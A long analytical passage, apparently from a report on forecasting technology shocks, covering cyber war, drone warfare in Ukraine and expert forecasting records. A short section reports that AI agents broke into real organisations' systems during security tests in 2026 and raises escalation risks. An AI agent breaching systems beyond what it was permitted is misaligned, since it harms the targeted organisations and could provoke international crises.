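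Thomas Rid, then a scholar of war at King's College London, replied to such warnings in an article, and later a book, called *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*. Following the Prussian theorist Clausewitz, he argued that an act of war must be potentially lethal, be a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and serve a political purpose. No cyber attack on record met all three conditions. The political ones were sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which are much older than computers. Even Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, counted as sabotage.

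Part of this is a matter of definition. A hacker who switches off an air-defence radar doesn't directly hurt anyone, even if bombers then attack and do. Rid's stronger claim was that cyber attacks alone would rarely achieve what governments go to war to achieve.

### The test in Ukraine

In January 2022, O'Hanlon (2022) urged the United States and its allies to repair their cyber defences to prepare for possible Russian or Chinese attacks. On 24 February, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems. The modems used a network owned by the American company Viasat, whose customers included Ukraine's armed forces. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, though the turbines kept running. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

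This was close to what Arquilla and Ronfeldt had described, an attempt to cut an army's communications at the start of a battle. Its military effect seems to have been modest. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first called it a huge loss of communications, but later that year he said the army had used the satellite link mainly as a backup. Ukrainian forces kept fighting, and Starlink terminals began arriving within days.

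Russian hackers also deleted data at government offices and tried to black out part of the power grid. In December 2023 they knocked out Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million customers, for several days. These attacks were serious, but missiles did far more damage than any cyber attack. By mid-November 2022, Ukraine's prime minister said, Russian strikes had disabled almost half of the country's energy system. Ukrainian engineers can also usually restore deleted files faster than they can replace destroyed transformers.

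Rid's prediction was therefore more accurate than Panetta's, and the war in Ukraine has been fought mostly with artillery, trenches and, increasingly, drones. But it is an imperfect test, because Ukraine had faced Russian hacking since 2014 and American companies helped defend it. Russia also expected to win within days, and may have wanted to capture the telephone network intact. O'Hanlon observes that only a war between near-equals could show how badly the United States has weakened itself by depending on computers. American agencies say that Chinese state hackers have already gained access to American power, water and transport systems. China might use that access in a war over Taiwan, but nobody without classified information is likely to know how well it would work.

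### The four questions

| | Precision weapons | Cyber attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who foresaw it? | American planners and Ogarkov, more than a decade before the Gulf War. | Arquilla and Ronfeldt in 1993. Later officials foresaw the attacks but expected worse effects. |
| How well did it perform? | Extremely well against unskilled armies in the open, less well against insurgents or enemies who hide and jam. | Very well for spying. As a weapon, it caused disruption that defenders usually repaired within days. |
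| How did it affect the conduct of war? | It allowed a few aircraft or guns to do the work of hundreds, and punished any force that stayed visible. | It became a routine companion to bombs and missiles, but replaced neither. |
| How did it affect the likelihood of war? | It may have made attacks on weak states seem cheap. There is no sign that it brought great powers to war. | No cyber attack has yet started a war between states. |

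The evidence that leaders go to war more readily when they expect fewer casualties is mostly indirect. The Washington Institute's *Will the United States Go to War?* (September 1990) predicted that the high casualties everyone expected would make President Bush less eager to fight while diplomacy still had a chance. If fear of heavy losses can delay a war, a war with light losses presumably makes the next one easier to start. But Bush went to war in January 1991 while his staff still expected thousands of deaths, so the effect of expected casualties cannot have been overwhelming.

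### Intrusions by AI agents

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. The incidents weaken the sceptical view of cyber attack in one respect. Skilled people have always been scarce, which limits how many targets a state can attack at once. If software can do much of their work, a government could attack many more targets, and a smaller country or a criminal group could attempt what once required a large intelligence agency. Defenders can use the same software to find and fix weaknesses, and nobody yet knows which side will gain more.

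The incidents don't show that a cyber attack can defeat an army or force a government to surrender. Ukraine's experience suggests that an agent would find it much harder to keep a country's electricity off for a month than to enter a company's network. The incidents are evidence for a higher *s*, though only for one kind of shock, and are much weaker evidence about *w1*.

No government or criminal ordered these attacks, which adds one danger that neither Rid nor Panetta had much reason to consider. If an agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company during a crisis, Chinese leaders would have to decide quickly whether to believe it was an accident.

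## Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine had almost no drone industry when Russia invaded in February 2022. By 2026 drones were causing most of the casualties on both sides, and both armies expected to lose any tank they drove near the front. Experts had argued about drones for a decade before the invasion, so we can check their forecasts if we identify which kinds of drones they meant.

The Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone that made headlines early in the war, has a 12-metre wingspan, costs several million dollars and drops guided bombs from several kilometres up. An *FPV drone* (first-person view) weighs a few kilograms and costs a few hundred dollars. Its pilot watches its camera feed and usually steers it into the target, so an army expects to lose every one it launches. A forecaster could easily be right about one of these types of drone and wrong about the other.

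### Forecasts before the invasion

T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel at the US National Defense University, came closest to foreseeing the small drones. Hammes (2014) argued in *The Future of Warfare* that commercial technology was shifting the advantage from a few complex weapons to many simple ones. Wedding photographers were already flying quadcopters, and he calculated that one carrying a three-ounce charge could wreck a parked aircraft. Larger drones could carry armour-piercing charges. An attack might succeed even if half the swarm failed. He told American forces to expect such attacks on every combat deployment within the decade.

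Some of his details were wrong. He expected drones to find their own targets, but most of the drones that changed the war in Ukraine had human pilots. In The Diplomat's *Future War* (2014), he predicted that drones would dominate the air and sea within a decade or two but take longer to master the ground. Small drones have had their greatest effect just above the ground. His advice to countries bordering Russia has held up better. Strategic Study India's *The Melians' Revenge* (2019) summarises his argument that cheap drones, missiles and improvised bombs could give small states an affordable defence.

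Most of the debate before 2022 was about large drones, especially after Azerbaijan used them to help defeat Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. Armenia lost about a third of its tanks in six weeks. Some commentators called the drones a "magic bullet", and a German defence institute concluded that the German army would have had little chance against them.

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) disagreed in "Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War", which developed an argument they had made before the invasion (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues 2021). They see air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, and explain how Azerbaijan won it against Armenia. Azerbaijan converted old An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them at the Armenian lines as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the biplanes, they revealed their positions, and Azerbaijani missiles and drones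 destroyed them. Turkish jammers blinded many of the other radars. Most of Armenia's air defences dated from the 1960s and 1970s. When better Russian systems arrived late in the war, the drones lost much of their advantage.

Calcara and colleagues also denied that drones help the weak. Azerbaijan was spending more than three times as much on defence as Armenia, and it had Turkey's support. Drones did not replace infantry either. Fog kept drones out of the battle for the city of Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces reached the city after a five-day march through forests and ravines, then fought for it street by street.

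A footnote limits this research to drones weighing more than 600 kg, but its advice also covers small drones. Calcara and colleagues reasoned that they had studied the wars with the most drones, so there was little reason to expect a transformation anywhere else. They urged governments to be cautious about moving to "cheap and small platforms", and mentioned Eastern Europe among the regions where drones would have inherent limits.

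Relying on the most drone-heavy wars up to 2021 was close to the mistake that AI-focused analysts accuse security specialists of making. Those wars were a poor guide to the next one, which used a different kind of drone in vastly greater numbers. Other scholars had relied on even less suitable cases. *The drone revolution?*, a review published by Cambridge University Press, finds that most studies of drone effectiveness focused on American interventions, where the enemy usually had few ways to shoot drones down.

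### Weapons and countermeasures

The TB2's success lasted three or four months. In the first weeks of the invasion, Russian columns advanced along roads with poorly organised air defences, and Ukrainian crews destroyed vehicles, supply trucks and missile launchers. After the front settled, Russia built up layers of missiles and jammers, and by the summer Ukraine was using its TB2s mainly for reconnaissance from a safe distance. That July, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*, rightly cited Ukraine as further evidence that large drones are vulnerable.

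Smaller drones changed how both sides used artillery. An operator finds a target, sends its position to a gun crew, watches where the first shell lands and tells the crew how to correct its aim. Ukrainians did this with shop-bought quadcopters and Russians with a small reconnaissance drone called the Orlan-10. Both sides had such drones from the start, so neither gained a lasting lead. Troops responded by spreading out, digging in and jamming the drones' signals, but they could no longer gather a large force unseen.

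Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council says that FPV drones appeared at the front in 2023 to make up for a shortage of artillery ammunition, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). To defend against them, soldiers welded cages onto vehicles, hung nets over roads, carried shotguns and attacked in smaller groups. Russia copied the weapon within months. According to Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026), Denis Manturov, a Russian deputy prime minister, claims that his country can now make more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, as many as it made in a month in 2023.

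Jamming was the best defence. An ordinary FPV drone needs a radio link to its pilot, and a jammer near the target can drown out the signal. In February 2025, *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a report from the London defence institute RUSI, estimated that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets because of jamming and other problems. If 70% fail, a crew that launches seven still has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. Seven drones at $500 each cost $3,500, which is very little for a chance to damage a tank. Pilots also switched frequencies, which usually helped for weeks or a few months, until the enemy's jammers covered the new ones.

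In 2024 Russian units began using drones that unwind a glass fibre behind them. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture, so jammers have no effect and the enemy can't locate the pilot from radio signals. The spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break. In early 2025 these drones helped Russia cut the road that supplied Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region. Ukraine was producing its own in large numbers later that year, so Russia's lead lasted roughly a year.

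Jamming cannot stop fibre-optic drones, so soldiers rely on nets, guns and finding the pilots. Novyny.LIVE's *Сырский* (2026) quotes Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, saying that his drone units suppressed more than 7,700 positions of Russian drone pilots in April 2026. The Institute for the Study of War observed that by August 2025 Russian drones had also begun to attack supply routes well behind the front. Dense air defences had previously kept both sides' aircraft from attacking such routes.

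A partly autonomous drone avoids jamming in another way: the pilot chooses a target, and an onboard computer keeps the drone pointed at it if the signal fails in the last few hundred metres. Smoke, camouflage and decoys can confuse the computer. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* also describes the first uses of full autonomy, but there is too little public evidence to say which side leads or how long any advantage has lasted.

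Interceptor drones gave Ukraine an affordable way to shoot down Russia's Shaheds. Russia began attacking Ukrainian cities in the autumn of 2022 with these propeller-driven drones, an Iranian design that costs tens of thousands of dollars each. Ukraine could not afford to keep shooting them down with missiles that cost a million dollars or more, so its engineers developed small interceptor drones that chase the Shaheds and cost a few thousand dollars. Crews were using them widely by 2025. Russia responded with jet-powered Shaheds, which are faster. A machine-gunner defending the capital says in the Kyiv Independent's *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (2026) that he has about five seconds to fire at a target.

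The Ukrainian outlet Texty counted more than 630 Russian drones over Kyiv between 1 August and 20 October 2026, using flight paths it reconstructed from the reports of monitoring channels. *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that this was twice the number in the same period of 2025, and that 22 Ukrainian teams were working on faster interceptors. The first interceptors had kept their advantage for about a year. Interceptors may suit Ukraine better than other countries. Experts quoted by Forces News point out that Ukraine's size gives crews time to track a drone, whereas the Baltic states would need thousands of interceptors to cover shorter distances.

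Ukraine's long-range drones attack oil refineries and other sites deep inside Russia. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports an estimate by RUSI's researchers that only about 10% reach their targets. Russia can shoot down most of the drones aimed at a well-defended site, but it has too many sites to defend them all, so Ukrainian planners look for unguarded ones where a small fire will spread. The RUSI Journal article *Precise Mass in Action* concludes from this campaign that current drones can have a strategic impact on the defender.

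Ukrainians use the term "middle strike" for attacks beyond the range of FPV drones, about 35 km, but short of the longest-range attacks, which begin at about 300 km. In the spring and summer of 2026, Ukrainian crews used drones controlled over satellite internet to attack highways that Russian troops had once considered safe for convoys. By autumn the campaign had dropped out of the news as Russia adapted, but it was still wearing down Russian forces, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (2026). Syrskyi had warned that Russia was forming four regiments, 24 battalions and 162 batteries to fight Ukrainian drones.

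Few of these advantages lasted more than a year, but their combined effect lasted longer. Together they created what soldiers call the *kill zone*, a belt on either side of the front in which drones quickly find and attack almost anything that moves. A Ukrainian officer told NPR (*Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone*, 2026) that a group in his sector needed four hours to walk one kilometre because the men had to hide whenever they heard a drone.

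### The figures for 2026

Ukraine counts drone hits from video. Crews upload each recording to Delta, a battlefield computer system, and a government technology agency called Brave1 checks it. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) explains this method and gives casualties for September. *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (UA.News, 2026) gives the monthly totals of hits.

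| Measure | Figure | Who produced it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian production in 2026 | 10 million drones of all types | President Zelenskyy's forecast, reported by NPR |
| Ukrainian capacity | Over 8 million FPV drones a year | The National Security and Defence Council's estimate of what factories could make |
| Russian production | Over 15,000 FPV drones a day, or about 5.5 million a year | Manturov's claim in a newspaper interview |
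| Russian plan for 2026 | 7.3 million FPV drones | Ukrainian military intelligence, quoted by Syrskyi |
| Hits by Ukrainian drones | About 106,000 in January and 257,000 in October | Ukraine's Defence Ministry, from checked video |
| Drones' share of Russian casualties | 71% in September (32,739 of 46,230) | Ukraine's General Staff; counts dead and severely wounded |
| Depth of the kill zone | 20 km | Viktor Trehubov, a Ukrainian military spokesman, in September |

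All these figures come from governments or armies at war. Video makes it harder to invent a hit, but Ukrainian units earn points toward equipment for verified hits, so they have a reason to claim as many as they can. It can also be hard to tell from a video whether a man is seriously wounded.

A NATO official cited in Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026) put total Russian losses since January at 455,000. In mid-November the Ukrainian ministry attributed more than 320,000 losses to drones, which is again about 70% of the official's total. This gives some support to the 70% figure, although the official counted all the wounded and may have relied partly on Ukrainian data.

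Other percentages measure different things. RUSI's February 2025 estimate of 60 to 70% covers damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, so its closeness to the 71% for casualties does not show that little has changed. The Security Council's 60% of Russian losses is for FPV drones alone. The ministry's 90%, reported in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026), is the share of all targets that Ukrainian forces hit with drones. The Australian Army Research Centre puts drones' share of battlefield casualties at about 80%.

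Estimates of the kill zone's depth also vary. Trehubov cited a depth of 20 km when explaining why Russia had largely stopped attacking with tanks. NPR gives 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 km) on each side of the front. FPV drones can fly farther than either estimate, but the danger decreases with distance because fewer drones patrol farther from the front.

Weather also still matters. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the forces' daily count of Russian soldiers hit fell from 688 to 437 on 13 November 2026, when Russian troops attacked in fog. The ministry verified about 5,700 hits a day in the first 17 days of that month, compared with 8,300 a day in October. A delay in checking videos may explain some of that decline.

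### Biddle and Horowitz

Stephen Biddle, whose study of the Gulf War emphasised skill as much as technology, argued in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023) that the war was much like earlier ones. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their original tanks in a year and a half, but few people had concluded that the tank was obsolete after heavier losses in earlier wars. Germany lost 113% of its starting number in 1943 alone, and Britain lost 98% in four days at Amiens in 1918.

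Biddle made a similar calculation for artillery. Assuming that guns caused 85% of Russian casualties, and using Ukraine's estimate of those casualties, he found that 100 Ukrainian shells killed or wounded about eight Russians. The figure was about two in the First World War and three in the Second. In his view, the increase was gradual because armies respond to deadlier weapons by spreading out and hiding. In a later essay, summarised in the Saltzman Institute's *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs*, he blamed the failure of Ukraine's 2023 offensive mainly on Russia's use of deep defence, an old and familiar method.

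Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, calls the new way of fighting *precise mass*. For 50 years rich armies had bought small numbers of accurate, expensive weapons. Cheap sensors, chips and commercial software now let many armies field accurate weapons in large numbers. He doesn't claim this makes tanks or artillery obsolete. In 2016 he, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann had argued that the drones of the time were unlikely to have much impact on wars between states, so his emphasis changed as the technology did. In May 2026 he wrote in War on the Rocks urging the US Navy to adopt precise mass.

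Biddle's assumption about artillery is now badly out of date, since drones cause most of the casualties. His tank comparison has a different problem because loss rates don't show where an army was willing to send its tanks. If commanders keep their tanks out of sight because drones would destroy them, losses fall even though drones have made tanks much less useful.

Biddle's measure of lethality still supports his argument. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, expects his country to make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). At that rate, it would have made about 7.5 million by mid-November. Dividing the ministry's 320,000 casualties by that number gives about four for every 100 drones, compared with Biddle's eight for every 100 shells. The comparison is rough because the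 ministry leaves out light wounds and includes casualties from other kinds of drone, and because many FPV drones attack vehicles or never leave the warehouse. But the comparison gives no sign that a typical FPV drone is far deadlier than a shell. Ukraine gets its results by using millions of drones, as Horowitz's term implies.

The front line has barely moved in four years, and infantry still have to take and hold ground, which also supports Biddle. But the infantry's job has changed. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told NPR that Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile in many places, whereas the armies of the First World War had thousands. Those soldiers mostly hide underground and report Russian movements to drone pilots, who do most of the killing.

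Biddle can explain this as more of the dispersal that armies have practised since 1914, but then any degree of dispersal could seem to confirm his theory. A better test is whether a skilled army can still concentrate enough force to break through, as attackers eventually did in 1918. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* explains why that has become harder. Long-range weapons can hit mine-clearing vehicles before they reach the front, and troops in neighbouring sectors can fire on the attackers without moving. No army has solved this yet. Biddle's view will look much stronger if one does, but it will be hard to defend if skilled armies fail for another decade.

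For now, Horowitz is more accurate about the weapons and Biddle about the result. Drones fit the definition of a technology shock, because an army without them would be at a severe disadvantage against one that has them. The Pentagon, which has the world's largest military budget, has been ordering FPV drones from a Ukrainian company. But Russia caught up so quickly that drones changed the balance between the two countries much less than they otherwise would have.

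### What the specialists got wrong

Specialists did not overlook drones. Hammes, a military specialist himself, described the weapon's main features eight years before the invasion, and even the sceptics discussed drones at length. The sceptics' claims, taken literally, have held up fairly well. Large drones did prove vulnerable, no kind of drone has made attacking easy, and close combat continues. Calcara and colleagues also wrote that drones alone could not overcome a stronger conventional army, and Ukraine has needed artillery, air defences and foreign aid as well as drones.

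They were much further off about scale. In December 2023 Zelenskyy's promise of a million drones in a year sounded extravagant, but his forecast for 2026 was ten million. Some officers took longer to accept the change than the scholars did. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, criticizes several senior Army leaders for still playing down cheap drones after three years of fighting.

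Almost nobody foresaw how fast the two armies would adapt. In a 2024 interview with INSS, the research institute where he works, Hammes said the general trend had held but the speed of adaptation surprised him, citing Ukrainian carpenters who built wooden drones with a range of 750 km. Forecasters had usually asked whether a particular drone could survive a particular defence, but engineers and soldiers kept changing both, sometimes within weeks.

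The forecasts of a quick Russian victory were a bigger mistake, and drones played little part in proving them wrong. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February 2022 that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian troops withdrew from the outskirts of the city at the end of March. They failed because their supplies ran short, their plan assumed little resistance, and Ukrainians fought hard with artillery and anti-tank missiles. Ukraine's few TB2s helped, but mass FPV attacks didn't begin until more than a year later.

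A specialist who had foreseen every detail of the FPV drone could therefore still have expected Kyiv to fall in three days. The analysts who expected this had counted Russian equipment, assumed that Russian forces could use it, and underrated the Ukrainian government's will to fight. These were mistakes about armies and politics, the subjects that specialists are supposed to know best. AI-focused analysts can reasonably cite them as a reason to doubt expert judgement, but not as examples of technological surprise.

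### Whether drones affected the decision to invade

There is little evidence that drones led Vladimir Putin to attack. Ukraine used a TB2 drone against a separatist gun in the Donbas in October 2021, and Putin complained about such drones to Turkey's president that December. He may have thought they showed that Ukraine was getting stronger and that waiting would make an invasion harder, which is the logic of preventive war. But Russia had already massed troops on the border in spring 2021, and its public demands were mostly about NATO. Ukraine had at most a few dozen TB2s, too few to change the military balance between the two countries.

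Putin's expectation of a quick victory probably mattered far more. He prepared for a short campaign against a government he expected to collapse, and he might have decided differently if he had expected years of fighting and hundreds of thousands of Russian deaths. Leaders who underrate weapons that help the defender can therefore be too willing to start a war. Foreseeing FPV drones would have given Putin one more reason for caution, so anticipating this technology shock might have lowered the risk of war.

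Azerbaijan is a better example of a country that drones may have encouraged to fight. In June 2020 it was preparing to buy armed drones from Turkey, and three months later it attacked. Before that war, Gilli and Gilli had predicted in *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* that drones were unlikely to promote conflict, because few countries could afford the supporting equipment and skilled crews. Azerbaijan could afford them, but it had also spent two decades building up its army with oil and gas money, and Turkey was ready to help, so we can't tell whether it would have waited without the drones.

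Drones may have done more to prolong the war in Ukraine than to start it. They allow Ukraine to hold a 700-mile front with very few infantry, and they allow Russia to keep up the pressure after losing much of its armour. The political scientist Amy Zegart argued before the invasion that drones would make it easier for governments to go on fighting because they save money and lives. Drones are cheap, but Russia is not saving lives. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging* (Rushton, 2026) reports that October 2026 was Russia's worst month for casualties since the invasion began. The losses continued in November while negotiators met in Abu Dhabi.

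## How well experts forecast sudden political and economic breaks

We need large sets of scored predictions, rather than examples of famous weapons, to measure how often experts miss a sudden change. Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, began collecting such predictions in the 1980s. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), he gathered about 29,000 from 284 specialists, on subjects ranging from the growth of emerging markets to the risk of conflict between states.

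### Experts against "more of the same"

Tetlock's specialists typically rated three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* gives the example of whether a government will lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock compared their answers with simple rules, including always predicting more of the same. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average specialist did slightly worse than that rule and only a bit better than chance.

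Popular accounts often turn Tetlock's findings into a claim that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, which Tetlock rejects. The economist Bryan Caplan also thinks the comparison is unfair. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the questions were hard and that there were few answers to choose from, which helps anyone who guesses. Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the specialists on the same questions.

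Tetlock's specialists would have scored better on average if they had extrapolated more from the past, although AI-focused analysts complain that specialists already extrapolate too much. But an average over thousands of ordinary questions is weak evidence of how well they forecast breaks. Tetlock used the *Brier score*, the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

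Suppose a break comes in one period out of ten. A rule that always puts the chance of a break at zero misses every break, but its average Brier score is 0.10, where lower is better. An expert who puts the chance at 60% before each break and 35% before each quiet period can clearly tell them apart, yet her average score is worse, at 0.126.

Some specialists also forecast better than others. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called those who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who combine many smaller ideas "foxes". The foxes sometimes forecast slightly better than the rule, while the hedgehogs did worse than random guessing. Analysts who predict the future of world politics from the arrival of superintelligence alone risk making the hedgehogs' mistake, as do specialists who explain every crisis by the balance of power.

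### Trained amateurs

In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers two years of the tournament, in which 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The same people tended to do well throughout, and they were more intelligent, more open-minded and better informed about politics than the rest. Training and teamwork also improved accuracy.

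There is little evidence that skilled amateurs forecast better than specialists. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review, sets aside Tetlock's first study because nobody had identified skilled amateurs to compare with the experts. The *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported in 2013 that the best methods from the tournament had forecast more accurately than the intelligence agencies, but the agencies' forecasts were secret.

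Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports by leading experts and posted them on an internal prediction market, where people from across the intelligence community bet points on the outcomes. On average, the market's probabilities were 11 percentage points closer to the truth than the reports'. However, the reports used words such as "moderate confidence", so other analysts had to estimate the probabilities they implied. A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, points out that these analysts' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's. The reports may have scored worse partly because they were vague.

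### Why two studies of officials disagree

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 usable forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit covering the Middle East and Africa. The unit attached probabilities to its forecasts in internal versions of its reports. One forecast, for example, was that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war in the next six months. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. They were also slightly underconfident, as events they called likely happened even more often than they predicted. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same pattern in a larger set of forecasts.

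Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that the conditions favoured accurate forecasting. About 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year, and over half earned a nearly perfect score, so many of the questions may have been easy. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* disputes this explanation because the analysts did just as well on the key judgements highlighted in their reports.

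A good average accuracy score can hide a failure to foresee a rare shock. Tetlock and Mellers wrote that an analyst whose only mistake was missing World War III shouldn't expect public acclaim. The Canadian unit's average Brier score was 0.074. One more forecast, giving a world war a probability of zero just before it broke out, would have worsened that average by less than 0.001.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found much worse results. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners while they attended courses at four defence institutions. They made 63,130 judgements, mostly about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. More than two-thirds would have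 scored better by answering 50% to everything.

The two studies are compatible. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own region, took their time, and had to defend their forecasts to a manager. Friedman's officials gave quick answers on many subjects, including some they knew little about. He presents his results as a measure of intuition, which still matters because leaders often decide in a hurry. He also found that two minutes of reading about earlier officials' overconfidence improved scores, mostly by making people more cautious. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, so few analysts get this kind of feedback.

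Friedman's most relevant finding for technology shocks is a bias towards saying yes. He asked half of a group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely the reverse was. The two averages should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110%. If officials answered a question about a technology shock the same way, they would tend to put *s* too high, which is the opposite of what AI-focused analysts say about them. The same bias could affect AI-focused analysts who spend their time on one vivid scenario.

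His data also offer some support for the other side, since statements that officials gave only a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. He advises readers to treat a 10% estimate as closer to 40%. That is reasonable for his survey, in which many of the statements were true, but it would be a poor rule for rare events. If a certain kind of war starts in 1% of years, an official's estimate of 10% for a given year is already too high, and raising it to 40% would increase the error.

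### Forecasts over 25 years

Few forecasting studies run long enough to catch a slow change in the balance of power. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) revisits questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 but could not fully score until 2022. One set was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, after at least one test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The other, which he asked only in 1997, was about changes to national borders, including successful secessions.

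Tetlock and colleagues report how many forecasts above 50% proved right and how many below 50% proved wrong. Readers can use these counts to calculate what share of real changes each group rated more likely than not, and how often it gave that rating to a change that never happened.

| Subject and group | Real changes flagged | Non-changes flagged | Warnings that proved right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 74% | 1.9% | 77% |
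| Nuclear weapons, others | 41% | 2.2% | 55% |
| Borders, specialists | 37% | 1.8% | 76% |
| Borders, others | 34% | 2.0% | 73% |

The nuclear specialists predicted far more of the changes than the others, without raising more false alarms. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, calls this a surprise because specialists usually have trouble beating well-informed generalists. Subject knowledge made almost no difference in forecasting border changes, and both groups missed nearly two-thirds of them.

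A plausible reason is that a nuclear programme takes years and leaves traces that an expert can interpret, while borders often change after an unexpected political crisis. If so, specialists should be better at forecasting the slow parts of a technology shock, such as building factories and training crews, than a government's sudden decision to attack. But the samples are tiny. Only 4 of 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and the percentages count the same events many times.

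Specialists' advantage on proliferation may also be fairly new. Friedman cites a study by Nicholas Miller of 199 judgements about proliferation in American intelligence estimates. Miller found that the judgements were very overconfident at first but improved over time. An early example of the problem is the CIA's prediction that the Soviet bomb would come later than it did.

In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists put it at 11% over the next 25 years, and the others at 18%. None had been used by 2022, so the specialists got the better score. Tetlock and colleagues warn that this kind of result is fragile, because a single nuclear war would have reversed it. Experts who give a catastrophe a lower probability than everyone else does will look more accurate until it happens. The 25 years without nuclear use also favour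 the specialists by only about 1.09 to one, since they had given that outcome an 89% chance and the others 82%.

### Recessions

Recessions are a much better test of whether experts foresee breaks, because they happen often and economists publish growth forecasts every month. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Those countries had 153 recessions, about one per country every ten years. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reports that the consensus of private economists had predicted only five of them by April of the year before.

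The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better. The economist Andrew Brigden found that it had predicted fewer than a quarter of the downturns he counted, even by the spring of the year in which they happened. He also found that since 1988 it had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* likewise finds that private and official forecasts are virtually identical.

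Economists' record of forecasting recessions may be the best evidence for the AI-focused complaint about experts. Economists have excellent data, hundreds of past recessions to learn from and strong financial incentives to be accurate, yet their forecasts still stay too close to the trend. They usually expect a recession year to be different but don't see how bad it will be until it is almost over. They also miss strong booms, so optimism alone can't explain the errors. An, Jalles and Loungani suspect that forecasters are slow to absorb any news, good or bad.

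The figure of 5 out of 153 overstates how unaware economists were of the risk, because a growth forecast doesn't give the probability of a recession. Suppose every economist sees a 30% chance that output will shrink by 2% and a 70% chance that it will grow by 2.5%. If each reports the probability-weighted average, the published consensus will be growth of 1.15%, with no sign that everyone saw a 30% chance of recession. Similarly, a specialist who writes that peace is most likely may still be worried about war.

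Simple indicators catch more recessions but also give false alarms. The economist Paul Samuelson joked in 1966 that the American stock market had predicted nine of the last five recessions. The yield curve, another indicator, compares interest rates on long and short loans. Short rates have risen above long ones before every American recession since the late 1960s. They did so again in 2022, but no recession followed in the next two years.

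### The Soviet collapse and the Arab uprisings

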